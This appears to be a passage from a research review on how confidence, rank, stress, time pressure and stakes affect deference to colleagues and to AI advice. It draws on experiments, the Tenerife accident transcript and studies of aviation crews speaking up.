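Blanchard and colleagues cite evidence that, in a pair, the less confident partner's confidence usually rises more than the other's falls. The pair then ends up more confident than its members were on average, whether or not it has become more accurate. According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, errors increased more in overconfident pairs than in underconfident or well-calibrated ones.

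A person who reports more confidence beside a confident partner may feel surer or may only want to appear surer. *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching* (Friedemann, Bang and Yeung, 2025) distinguished these explanations in online experiments with 29 and 59 people. Participants judged simple images alongside partners they believed were earlier participants. The partners were computer-generated and all were right 80% of the time, but some were overconfident and others underconfident. On a third of trials, participants could ask for more information before giving a final answer, and their choices showed how sure they privately felt.

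Participants matched their partner's confidence in both versions of the experiment. In one version, they learned after each trial whether they had been right, and the more confident person's answer counted for the pair. They changed their confidence ratings but not how often they asked for more information, so they were apparently adjusting only what they reported. In the other version, they received no feedback, and their requests for information changed along with their ratings, so the partner's confidence had evidently affected how sure they really felt.

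This matters for safety because the confident partners were no more accurate than the others. A colleague's confidence can apparently make people feel less need to check, even when it is unrelated to who is right.

### What overconfident people gain, and when they pay for it

Overconfidence can bring status as well as mistakes, which gives people less reason to unlearn it. Cameron Anderson and three colleagues reported in 2012 that overconfident people attained higher standing in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups, and that their behaviour made them appear competent. A person who sounds sure can therefore gain influence before anyone finds out whether they are right.

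In Wesson's experiments, more confident speakers seemed more competent, but listeners liked them less if they were too confident. Wesson also describes a 1971 study by London, McSeveney and Tropper in which a moderately confident argument about a court case was more persuasive than a highly confident one. That result may not apply widely, because all the participants were women judging a single case, and most other research finds that the surest speaker has the most influence.

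Confident people more clearly lose credibility when they are shown to be wrong. In the first study in *Cheap talk and credibility*, showing confidence made accurate advisers more credible, but confident advisers who were inaccurate received low ratings. In the second study, people trusted confident advisers when information about accuracy was unavailable or cost them something to obtain.

Even readily available information about accuracy does not always help. Wesson describes a 2004 study by Price and Stone in which people saw how two advisers had performed. One was extremely confident, more than their accuracy justified, while the other was moderately confident and well calibrated, and 74% preferred the overconfident one. The two findings may be compatible, because it is easier to notice when someone is flatly wrong than when someone who is often right claims too much.

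Noticing the second kind of fault takes a long record. Suppose a colleague always says "90% sure" but is right only 70% of the time. Over ten independent decisions, there is a 15% chance that the colleague will be right at least nine times and so look at least as accurate as claimed. A colleague who is right 90% of the time has a 26% chance of getting two or more wrong. Ten outcomes are not enough to tell the two apart reliably, and many important decisions do not come up ten times.

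Confidence also makes people less likely to compile such a record. *Cheap talk and credibility* reports that people were less likely to check advice for accuracy when the adviser gave it confidently. An overconfident adviser may therefore stay influential for a long time, because the people best placed to discover the mistakes see little reason to look for them.

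## Does pressure make people defer more?

Pressure makes people defer more in some situations and less in others. Deadlines often make people rely more on a machine's advice when they see it from the start, but can make them rely on it less when they have already given their own answer. In the best-known experiment on threat, people under stress deferred to a partner more often, whether or not the partner outranked them. Higher stakes made people defer less to a machine's wrong advice in some experiments and more in another. No published experiment appears to have tested whether stress makes a confident speaker more persuasive.

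### Time, threat and stakes

In an emergency, people usually have little time, face some danger and know that a mistake will have serious consequences. These pressures also occur separately. A clerk working through routine claims to meet a quota is short of time but in no danger, and a board with a month to consider a merger has a lot at stake but no need to hurry.

Deadlines, higher stakes and threats could well push deference in different directions. If people weigh the time a check takes against its benefit, as described earlier, a deadline makes that time harder to spare, whereas higher stakes increase the benefit. A threat doesn't directly change either, but fear may narrow what people notice. An experiment that combined a tight deadline with a large reward might find no change in deference because the two effects cancelled out.

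### Threat-rigidity and groupthink

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed threat-rigidity theory in 1981. It holds that when threatened, individuals, groups and organisations take in less information and fall back on familiar responses, and control moves towards the top of the hierarchy. According to Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Staw and his colleagues saw this centralisation of authority as adaptive because it gives responsibility to the people most central to the organisation's values and goals.

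Some of the older support for centralisation is historical. Driskell and Salas cite a 1940 study by Hertzler, who found that practically every dictatorship he examined had followed a period of stress or emergency. But Hertzler started from dictatorships and looked backwards, so his study can't show how often an emergency leads to one.

The main criticism of threat-rigidity theory is that researchers use it loosely. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of work and found that much of it had strayed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments, while the theory had developed little. They ask researchers to specify which threats produce rigidity, and under what conditions. Without such limits, almost any reaction to a crisis could count as support for the theory. For example, researchers could call a firm rigid for handing every decision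 to its chief executive or for continuing to consult everybody out of habit.

Direct tests give the theory partial support. In 1985, Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly studied 24 groups in a management simulation and found that threat reduced information processing but did not centralise control. A later experiment found both effects. Researchers gave 27 three-person teams a complex planning problem and told some of them that the oxygen level might drop while they worked, although it never did. The threatened teams processed less information, discussed the problem less and had more controlling leaders. Physical danger may centralise control even though the risk of losing a business game does not, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. The evidence that threatened groups use less information is more consistent. Using less information could itself increase deference,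 because a group that talks less will hear fewer objections to its leader's plan.

Groupthink is a theory about agreement more than rank. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced it in 1972, drawing on American foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want unanimity so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They keep their doubts to themselves and take each other's silence for consent. Janis thought this was more likely when the group faced an outside threat and its leader was pushing a favoured solution.

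Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller argued in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) that the case for groupthink rests heavily on decisions already known to have gone badly, and that research had not supported the full theory. Janis did compare failed decisions with successful ones, including the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but he knew how each one had ended when he judged how well the group had deliberated.

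A related theory requires neither danger nor close friendship. *Groups as epistemic providers* (2006) attributes pressure towards uniform opinions and autocratic leadership to a need for closure, the desire to reach a definite answer and be done with the question. A deadline should strengthen that desire. *Autocracy bias in informal groups under need for closure* (2003) reports an experiment in which groups under time pressure had more unequal discussions than other groups, and the members at the centre of those discussions seemed to have more influence over the decision. However, the experiment measured perceived influence, and the members who dominated may have known more than the others.

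### Sailors and the threat of tear gas

Driskell and Salas tested the centralisation hypothesis on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student sat alone and watched a recording of his partner, which he thought was live closed-circuit television. Half the students saw a "Lieutenant Webster", who outranked them, and half saw a "Seaman Webster", whom they outranked.

The student then looked at 25 slides. For each one, he chose which of two black-and-white patterns had more white, saw his partner's choice, and gave a final answer. The researchers had picked slides on which people were about equally likely to choose either pattern, and scripted the partner to disagree most of the time. They measured how often a student kept his own answer after a disagreement.

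To create stress, the experimenters told some of the students that a small amount of tear gas would enter the room during the task, as in a training drill the students knew and disliked. Warning signs and exhaust vents made the threat believable, but no gas was released. The experimenters also told these students that only their own final score would count as the team's score.

| Student's rank | Kept own answer when calm | Kept own answer under stress |
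|---|---|---|
| Below his partner | 57% | 41% |
| Above his partner | 73% | 60% |

Juniors gave way more under stress, which fits reports of junior pilots holding back in emergencies. Seniors also gave way more, by almost as much, though they should have given way less if stress centralised authority. The gap between the ranks was 16 percentage points in calm conditions and 18 under stress, a difference that chance could easily produce. Driskell and Salas conclude that stress made everyone more receptive to a partner's views.

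In studies of military teams that Torrance described in 1967, members under stress deferred more to their leaders, but the leaders also sought other people's judgement more. Lanzetta (1955) found that stress made four-person groups discuss more and ask for opinions more often. By contrast, Hamblin (1958) found that groups in a crisis were more likely to accept their leader's suggestions.

The Navy experiment tests one prediction well, but it leaves out most of what happens when a real group argues. The partners never talked. A student saw only which pattern Webster had chosen, so Webster could not sound sure or hesitant, and the experiment did not vary expressed confidence. A senior also could not interrupt his partner or stop asking for his opinion, as leaders do to take control.

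The stress also combined threat with added responsibility. A student who knew that the team's result depended on him might have followed his partner to share the blame, even without tear gas. Driskell and Salas suggest this explanation, and also that people under stress may want more information to test their own view against. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Because the slides had no clear answer, the students gave up nothing by deferring. Someone with good evidence for his own answer might not have deferred. The students also could not prevent the gas by doing well, whereas a crew that handles an engine fire correctly removes the danger. Driskell and Salas mention this last limitation, and add that leaders of large organisations may still centralise under stress, because they have many sources of information and can choose to rely on a trusted few.

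### Other evidence on threat

Cingl (2018), in *Social learning under acute stress*, criticises the Navy study for measuring conformity crudely and for giving no evidence that the students were under stress. The second criticism is too strong, since the threatened students reported feeling more panicky, but nobody measured their physical response. Cingl measured this in his own experiment with 140 people. Half of them did a mock job interview in front of a silent committee in white coats, then counted down from 4,578 in steps of 17. Their levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose well above those of people who did a calm version of the same activities.

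Everyone then tried to work out which of two bags a computer had picked. They saw a few marbles drawn from the bag, estimated how likely each bag was, and revised their estimate after seeing which bag other participants thought more likely. Before the interview, people had shifted their estimates about 2.7 percentage points more in response to other people's choices than to a marble. Stress changed this difference by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.9, so a large effect is unlikely.

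The results may differ because Cingl's participants had evidence of their own, while the Navy students were more or less guessing. Stress may increase deference mainly in people who have little other information. Nobody has tested that directly, and the experiments also differed in the kind of stress and in whether rank was involved.

The emotions people feel in a crisis may affect deference as much as the crisis itself. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* describes research in which anxiety made people take more advice, apparently by lowering their self-esteem, whereas anger made them take less. A frightened team might therefore defer to an adviser more than an angry team would.

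Threat can also make people stubborn rather than deferential. Across the three studies in *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental*, members of groups that disagreed about a task held on to their initial views more rigidly when they felt threatened than when they felt challenged. This fits the idea that threatened people fall back on what is familiar. A group of such people could deadlock, or its leader could impose a decision that nobody else has accepted.

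The person with formal authority does not always dominate in a crisis, either. *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* describes 40 teams, each with a leader, an expert and a member with no power. Teams were more likely to name the expert as their most influential member when the expert was competent, and the leader when the expert was incompetent. These teams could evidently tell whether their expert was competent, but a group facing an unfamiliar emergency may be unable to.

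### Deadlines and machine advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. Some people saw the recommendation straight away, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. To create time pressure, the researchers added a 60-second countdown to each puzzle. The clock turned red at zero, but people could still answer.

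In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock. Those who saw the advice straight away followed 56% of the AI's poor recommendations with the clock and 51% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people who had worked with the clock kept up their faster pace after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

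In the second experiment, each of 316 people worked either with or without the clock throughout. This time, the clock raised the rate from 41% to 59% among people who saw the advice straight away. Among those who answered before seeing the advice, the rate went from 36% to 44%, which was not a clear increase. In a third group, which received a random mix of early advice, late advice and no advice, the rate fell slightly.

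More deference did not make the AI less useful. With early advice, average scores fell only from 77% to 74% under time pressure, while the time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41. People working without AI dropped from 66% to 51%. The AI was therefore worth about 11 points to people with plenty of time and 23 points to people in a hurry, even though the hurried ones followed more of its bad advice. (The measure also counts a valid second-best medicine as bad advice, and some people would have made the same mistakes alone.)

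Greater dependence on a machine can help or harm, depending largely on how reliable the machine is. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

Whether a deadline increases deference seems to depend on whether the person or the machine answers first. Swaroop and colleagues summarise work by Cao and others, who separated the time people had to form a first answer from the time they had to reconsider it after advice. Shortening the first stage did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and shortening the second usually reduced it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, also cites earlier evidence that people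 given more time were more likely to switch to an AI's recommendation. A possible explanation is that changing one's mind takes time, so a hurried person tends to keep whichever answer is already there, the machine's or their own.

Time pressure can worsen decisions without making people defer too much. In Rieger and Manzey's *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (2020), people had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image of luggage, working either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance, as it did for people working alone. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people without an aid. In most cases, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have done by itself, so people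 with an aid would often have done better if they had deferred to it more.

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) gave 302 people a harder task. They had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw an AI's opinion and answered again. The AI was right on about half the reviews. With a 30-second limit, people finished in about 20 seconds, and their accuracy fell. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

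In Haduong and Smith's study, people with an AI that explained its answers became worse under the time limit at both resisting wrong advice and accepting right advice. Haduong and Smith suggest that the time limit made people rely on the AI more, but this doesn't fit the results well, because simply obeying the AI would have made people better at accepting right advice. They seem to have become worse at telling right advice from wrong. In a statistical model, though, the type of pressure did not significantly predict either resisting wrong advice or accepting right advice.

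Time pressure may also affect trust in people and in machines differently. *Under Pressure*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, found that people with enough time were especially inclined to reject poor advice from an AI. Time pressure weakened that tendency but did not make them use good AI advice more. With human advisers, it increased agreement only when the advice was highly accurate. A single thesis is weak evidence for this difference, however.

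### Pathologists with ten seconds

The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is the study closest to professional practice. Pathology experts judged images with and without an AI program, and in each condition they judged half the images against a ten-second countdown. The program led them to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% either way.

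That is weak evidence that time limits make no difference. There were so few cases that the true rate could have risen or fallen by about four percentage points undetected. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases to get through, which may feel quite different from having a timer on each one.

The errors did appear to be more severe under the time limit. In those 38 cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But individual errors varied so much that chance alone would produce a gap this large about a fifth of the time, even if we treat every case as independent. It is reasonable to suspect that the time limit made the errors worse, but the study doesn't establish it.

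There is better evidence that the experts moved closer to the program when hurried. Their average reliance on the normalised measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. This was about as large as the difference between adjacent experience bands (for example, 5 to 10 years in the field and 10 to 15). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, which used the same design, also found greater reliance under time pressure. But when time was short, reliance depended less on whether the program agreed with an expert's own mistaken first estimate.

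Some of these changes may also be the ordinary inconsistency mentioned earlier, since nobody did a second round unaided. How much of the 7% this inconsistency explains depends on two numbers that Rosbach and colleagues don't report: how many times an expert was right and the program wrong, and how often an unaided expert crosses the 25% line on a second look.

If the program was wrong on six of the 20 images and experts were initially right two-thirds of the time, there would be 112 cases in which the expert started out right and the program was wrong. If 10% of those answers would have changed from right to wrong without the program's advice, ordinary inconsistency would account for about 11 of the 38 errors, and the rate of automation bias would be about 5% instead of 7%. If 20% would have changed, inconsistency would account for about 22 errors, and the rate would be about 3%. These inputs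 are guesses, but they show that inconsistency could explain a minor or a major part of the result. The researchers have published their raw data, so somebody could at least count how often experts went from right to wrong when the program was right, since deference to bad advice can't explain those changes.

Inconsistency could also account for some of the apparent rise in reliance. The normalised measure counts movement in any direction, so a person who ignores the program but gives a different answer the second time still scores above zero. If people are more erratic when they hurry, their scores will rise even if the program influences them no more than before. A second analysis took direction into account and found that the program's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but it has a milder form of the same problem. An expert whose hurried first estimate was far off will probably make a second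 estimate that is closer to the truth, and often closer to the program's answer as well. A comparison group that made both estimates without the program would show how much of the rise comes from inconsistency.

### When more depends on the answer

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a bigger reward made people accept fewer wrong answers from the AI. Haduong and Smith found that when each wrong answer cost 80 cents, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy hardly changed.

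In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) found that people deferred more to an AI when the stakes were higher. Fifty-two people diagnosed a fictional bone disease in creatures made of blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right about 70% of the time. Some expected a bonus of up to £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. Others expected up to £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target, and read that it was life-threatening. With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it made more mistakes on the cases the AI got wrong.

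In Johnson's study, when stakes were low, taking one standard deviation longer to decide was associated with about three times the odds of keeping a correct answer when the AI disagreed. When stakes were high, taking longer made almost no difference to those odds (3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99). Johnson says that people with high stakes deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer, but his figures suggest only that they lost the advantage seen with low stakes. He did not control how long people took, and they probably spent longer on the cases they found hard.

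The mazes and the block creatures may have produced opposite results because anyone who works hard enough at a maze can see whether the AI's path reaches the exit. The block creatures were ambiguous, and looking longer didn't necessarily resolve the doubt. Higher stakes may therefore reduce deference when effort can reveal the answer. When it can't, people may worry more and follow the machine to avoid being solely responsible, which is one of Johnson's explanations.

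### Stress and the confident speaker

These studies don't show whether people under pressure defer more to a confident colleague. The Navy students never learned how sure their partner was. Cingl's participants stated their confidence as a percentage, but others saw only which bag they had chosen. His experiment would have tested the question if he had shown the percentages instead.

Besides the groups whose discussions became more unequal under time pressure, the nearest evidence is an experiment on dominance. *Highly dominant individuals are endorsed as leaders when threat of conflict* (Hedrih, 2023) reports that people supported highly dominant leaders, who tended to punish others, when there was serious conflict within the group but not when there was little. Dominant people may often sound confident, but a group might want such a leader to keep order without thinking that he is more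 likely to be right.

People under stress may defer more to confident advisers because they have less attention to spare for an adviser's reasons, and tone of voice is quick to judge. But stress may instead make people less sure of themselves, in which case they would move towards every adviser, including hesitant ones. It might also make them more suspicious of someone who sounds certain when the facts are plainly unclear.

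A direct test would use advisers who are equally accurate but express different levels of confidence, and would put half the listeners under stress. Suppose calm listeners gave the confident adviser a weight of 0.5 and the hesitant one 0.3. If stress raised these to 0.6 and 0.4, people would be deferring more in general, but confidence would have no more influence than before. If stress raised only the confident adviser's weight, to 0.6, the common belief about crises would have some support. Researchers would need to test a deadline, a threat and a large reward separately, since the evidence on machines gives little reason to expect all three to have the same effect.

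## Do crews speak up in emergencies, and are they heard?

In nearly every airline accident whose cockpit transcript researchers have studied, someone said something was wrong. Often the warning came too late, or the person who heard it was busy with something else. It is much harder to say how often speaking up (voicing a safety concern to someone able to act on it) prevents an accident, because the flights it saves rarely appear in accident records.

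### What the crew said at Tenerife

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway on the Spanish island of Tenerife, killing 583 people. Both had been diverted there because of a bomb at another airport. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so controllers had both 747s taxi along the runway. The KLM aircraft reached the far end and turned round for take-off while the Pan Am aircraft was still on the runway. Low cloud hid both from the control tower.

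The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reproduces the cockpit recordings in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, its account of the accident. About a minute before the collision, KLM's first officer, the second pilot, told the captain they had no clearance from air traffic control. The captain said he knew, and told him to ask for it. The tower then approved the route they would fly after take-off, which is not permission to take off. While the first officer was still reading the route back, the captain released the brakes and opened the throttles. The first officer finished with "we're now at take-off".

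The controller thought this meant that the aircraft was waiting in position, and told the crew to stand by. At the same moment, Pan Am's crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions interfered with each other, and the KLM crew heard a whistle lasting three or four seconds. In a clearer exchange, the tower then asked Pan Am to report when it had left the runway, and Pan Am agreed.

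KLM's flight engineer, the third member of the crew, evidently heard this. "Is he not clear, then?" he asked, 21 seconds after the captain had released the brakes. When the captain didn't catch the question, the engineer repeated it, this time naming Pan American. The captain answered emphatically, "Oh, yes." The exchange took just over three seconds. Nobody objected again, and the aircraft collided about 12 seconds later by the transcript's timings, or 13 according to the Spanish investigators.

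Both of the captain's juniors had spoken up. The captain acted on the first officer's statement of fact, but he could settle the engineer's question just by sounding sure. The engineer might have done better to say that Pan Am had only just promised to report when it was clear of the runway, since the captain would have had to deal with that evidence.

### Later accounts of the captain's rank

The recording doesn't show why the engineer and first officer said nothing more, and neither survived. The Spanish investigators suggested that the captain's "great prestige" may have influenced both, making it hard for them to imagine such an expert making so large an error. If so, the engineer may have believed the captain rather than doubted him and not dared to say so.

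The Spanish Secretary of Civil Aviation's *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) lists the emphatic answer as one of four parts of the fundamental cause, along with taking off without clearance. Its contributing factors include the captain's growing tension over strict Dutch limits on working hours, the shifting cloud, the overlapping radio messages and the unclear wording, but not the crew's deference. A statement of cause reproduced by Aviation Safety Network gives more weight to a misunderstanding between people using their usual terminology.

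Later accounts are more definite about the influence of rank. The FAA writes that investigators believed the others stopped questioning the captain because of his senior position in the company. Becker and Ayton (2024) write in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* that the investigation identified a steep "authority gradient" and that the captain suppressed his crew's concerns. In the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's video *Learning from the Tenerife Disaster*, the engineer repeats his question in a "more timorous voice" and the captain replies angrily. The FAA's transcript describes the captain only as emphatic. Road Safety Education Victoria's teaching case, *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Tenerife*, attributes the engineer's concern to the first officer.

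Rank may still have mattered, as it did for the Navy students in Driskell and Salas's experiment. But the recording is equally consistent with a crew that trusted an expert or had no time for a third attempt.

### Evidence that crews stay silent

Harper, Kidera and Cullen tested first officers more directly in a 1971 simulator study. Captains pretended to be incapacitated during the landing approach, and about 25% of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take over. First officers who failed to act may have been reluctant to take control from a captain, or may not have realised in time that anything was wrong. The captains also weren't arguing for a mistaken plan, so the study provides little evidence about whether a confident answer stops people from speaking up.

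In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) studied 37 major accidents involving US airlines between 1978 and 1990. Becker and Ayton report that the NTSB found crew members had inadequately monitored or challenged a colleague's errors in 31 of the accidents (84%). The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter about the study, counts 302 errors, 70 of them failures to monitor or challenge.

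The 84% is less surprising given that the NTSB selected accidents to which the crew's own actions contributed, since an error that a colleague catches in time seldom ends in an accident. The figure also combines people who noticed an error and kept quiet with people who never noticed it. The NTSB did not try to separate the two groups, because a lapse of attention rarely leaves evidence in the wreckage.

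The letter reports that investigators found 51 poor tactical decisions, such as continuing an unstable approach instead of climbing away for another attempt. Nobody challenged 28 of them, and 20 of those 28 were failures to act. A first officer can easily point out that the captain has forgotten to flip a switch, since nobody can dispute it. It is harder to say that the captain should have abandoned the landing by now, because the first officer has to decide that the captain's judgement is wrong and choose when to say so, with no signal to mark the right moment. The NTSB suggests that first officers may wait in the hope that the captain will correct the error, or worry that a challenge will look like an attack on the captain's authority.

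### Concerns in 172 accident transcripts

*Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) examines 172 English-language transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018. Research assistants coded 14,128 conversational turns by captains, first officers and flight engineers, where a turn is everything one person says before someone else speaks. At least one crew member raised a concern in 170 of the 172 accidents (98.8%). One of the two exceptions was an Air India flight destroyed by a bomb. On average, crew members raised concerns in 14% of the turns in a transcript.

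This finding is compatible with the NTSB's because the two studies counted different things. Noort and colleagues counted accidents in which somebody raised at least one concern, while the NTSB counted those in which somebody let at least one error pass, and both can happen on the same flight. For Noort and colleagues, one remark by anyone was enough, even the captain. They counted a co-pilot's "lot of birds here" on a military flight, although it came too late to prevent a crash that killed 24 people.

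Noort and colleagues also contrast their result with earlier research in which people voiced only about 44% of their concerns. The two figures aren't comparable, because the 44% is a share of concerns and the 98.8% is a share of accidents. If a crew has eight separate concerns and a 44% chance of voicing each one, the chance that it voices at least one is 1 − 0.56⁸, or 99%. The transcripts therefore don't show that real danger makes people more outspoken. They also don't show how many concerns people kept to themselves.

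### How colleagues responded

The research assistants also coded how others responded within the next three turns. They scored a response −1 if it rejected the concern, 0 if it ignored it, 1 if it agreed verbally and 2 if it led to immediate action. The 1,090 responses averaged 0.89, close to the score for verbal agreement. In 82 accidents, every response was favourable. In another 33 accidents, crews ignored or rejected concerns repeatedly, in one case 33 times.

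Some of the ignored warnings were quite direct. On a Kalitta cargo flight, the flight engineer warned the pilots twice about low airspeed, the second time telling them to keep their speed up. They were looking for a strobe light that marked the approach, and the aircraft stalled. On a TWA flight, the first officer complained several times that the altitude reading was jumping around while the captain was trying to see the ground. These captains may have had too little attention to spare, whatever they thought of the person speaking. In that case, encouraging junior crew to be bolder would have helped only if it also got the captains to stop looking outside.

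In other cases the captain listened, but too late. When an Aeroflot co-pilot asked to abandon a dangerous landing, the captain asked why before agreeing. Even a response given the most favourable code, "immediate action", may have been no use. One example is from United Airlines flight 173, whose captain told the first officer to declare an emergency when the engines were already failing for lack of fuel. Elsewhere in the paper, Noort and colleagues cite the same flight as a crash that followed an ignored fuel shortage. The code covers only how people responded to one remark, so it can miss a problem that they had neglected for much longer.

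Noort and colleagues conclude that poor listening made people speak up less. The relationship is weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between transcripts, and its direction is unclear. Higher scores on their scale mean better listening, so the negative coefficient (−0.20) would normally mean that crews who listened better raised fewer concerns. That would make sense, since people don't need to repeat a concern once someone has dealt with it. The researchers may have reversed the scale for this analysis. Even if they did, they averaged both measures over each whole transcript, so the result can't show that people went quiet after a dismissive reply.

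### Hierarchy and training

According to Noort and colleagues, crews responded less favourably to concerns from first officers and flight engineers than to those from captains. They also report that responses improved after about 1981, when airlines began introducing crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and challenge errors.

For both findings, the printed p-value doesn't match the other statistics. For the difference between ranks, the paper gives an F value of 1.345 with 1 and 229 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.002, but those F and degrees-of-freedom values imply a p-value of about 0.25, which is not close to significant. For the improvement after 1981, the printed p-value is below 0.001, but the other figures imply about 0.20. A misprint in the degrees of freedom could explain the mismatches, but both findings are uncertain until someone checks the data.

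The evidence on national culture is somewhat clearer. Power distance is the degree to which people accept inequalities of power as legitimate or unavoidable. Noort and colleagues scored each airline using a standard index of power distance for the country where it was registered. When the score was 50 points higher, the odds that a junior crew member would raise a concern were about one-third lower, and the odds that a captain would were about one-third higher. However, juniors who did speak up did not get a worse response in countries with high power distance.

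This suggests that hierarchy has more effect on whether juniors speak up than on how captains respond. But the index describes countries, and the researchers didn't know the pilots' nationalities. Airlines in different countries may also differ in equipment, training and how comfortably their crews speak English.

Speaking up became less common over the decades, although Noort and colleagues had expected the spread of training to make it more common. They suggest that crews who listen better need fewer repeated warnings. The training may also have worked by preventing accidents on some flights where people spoke up effectively, which kept those flights out of the accident records. The changes in both speaking and listening appeared mainly in countries with low power distance, which might mean that the training suits those countries better. But airlines adopted it at different times, and much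 else in aviation changed over the same years, so a change from before to after 1981 can't establish what the training did.

### Accidents with the captain at the controls

In an airline cockpit, one pilot flies while the other monitors, and they usually swap roles from one flight to the next. If first officers hesitate to correct captains, accidents should be more common when the captain flies and the first officer monitors. The NTSB found that the captain had been flying in more than 80% of the 37 accidents it studied, but it drew no conclusion from that figure alone.

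Becker and Ayton tested the pattern on more recent events, using a commercial database of accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2020. They excluded purely technical failures and events involving more than one aircraft, such as the Tenerife collision. They could tell who was flying in 841 of the remaining 2,293 events. The captain was flying in 597 (71%) of those 841, and in 163 (80%) of the 204 in which the aircraft was destroyed or damaged beyond repair.

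The 1,452 events where the role is unknown probably don't explain the whole difference. For captains and first officers to be equal overall, captains would need to have been flying in only about 38% of those events. That is possible, but investigators would have to be much more likely to mention who was flying when it was the captain.

Becker and Ayton assume that captains fly half of all flights. They checked this against 30 collisions with birds and other wildlife, which shouldn't depend on who is flying. The captain was flying in 14 of them. That fits an even split, but with so few cases, it also fits any share between roughly 30% and 64%.

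Changes of control also complicate the count. The researchers recorded the captain as flying if the captain took over from a first officer in difficulty before the crash, or if both pilots were using the controls at once. As a deliberately harsh test, they reassigned all 107 such events to the first officer, which left 490 events with the captain flying and 351 with the first officer flying. The table shows how much the result depends on these choices.

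| How control changes are counted | Share of flights flown by captains | Event rate with captain flying, relative to first officer |
|---|---|---|
| As the researchers recorded them | 50% | 2.4 times |
| As the researchers recorded them | 60% | 1.6 times |
| All reassigned to the first officer | 50% | 1.4 times |
| All reassigned to the first officer | 60% | 0.9 times |

The difference disappears only when both changes are made. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, since some of the reassigned events began with the captain flying. That row would be more realistic if captains flew more than their share of difficult flights, and there is some reason to think they do. Regulators require the captain to fly in certain low-visibility conditions and at a few demanding airports, and a captain can choose to take any landing that looks difficult.

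The main comparison doesn't adjust for such conditions. Becker and Ayton say that captains are rarely required to fly the plane themselves, and they treat bad weather, difficult terrain and time pressure as part of normal operation because a well-trained crew should manage them. Storms are still more dangerous than clear weather, even though it may be fair to expect crews to handle them. A better test would compare captains and first officers landing at the same airports in similar weather. The wildlife strikes can't replace that test because they only indicate how often captains and first officers fly on average, which may differ from how often each flies in a storm.

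Even if the difference is real, silence may not be the cause. A captain who is flying has to control the aircraft and manage the emergency at the same time. The NTSB cites a NASA simulator experiment in which captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when flying than when monitoring. First officers also tend to have less experience, so they may miss errors that a captain would notice.

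### Flights missing from the accident records

Studying only accidents can make silence look far more common than it is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flights on which the captain makes a dangerous mistake, the first officer speaks up on 900 and stays silent on 100. If 5% of the flights with a warning crash, and 50% of those without one, there are 45 crashes after a warning and 50 after silence. An investigator who studied only the crashes would find silence in 53% of them, although it occurred on 10% of all the flights.

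The same investigator would find that somebody had spoken up in nearly half the crashes, and might conclude that warnings do little good. In fact, they cut the risk by nine-tenths. The general relationship is

odds of speaking up in accidents = odds of speaking up in all emergencies × (accident risk after speaking up / accident risk after silence)

In the study by Noort and colleagues, the odds of speaking up in accidents were 170 to 2, or 85 to 1. The odds across all emergencies would be the same if speaking up made no difference to the risk of an accident, and 850 to 1 if it cut that risk by 90%. Accident transcripts alone can't show which is true. Noort and colleagues acknowledge that they had no recordings of normal flights or close calls, which airlines protect carefully. Their finding still shows that speaking up doesn't guarantee safety.

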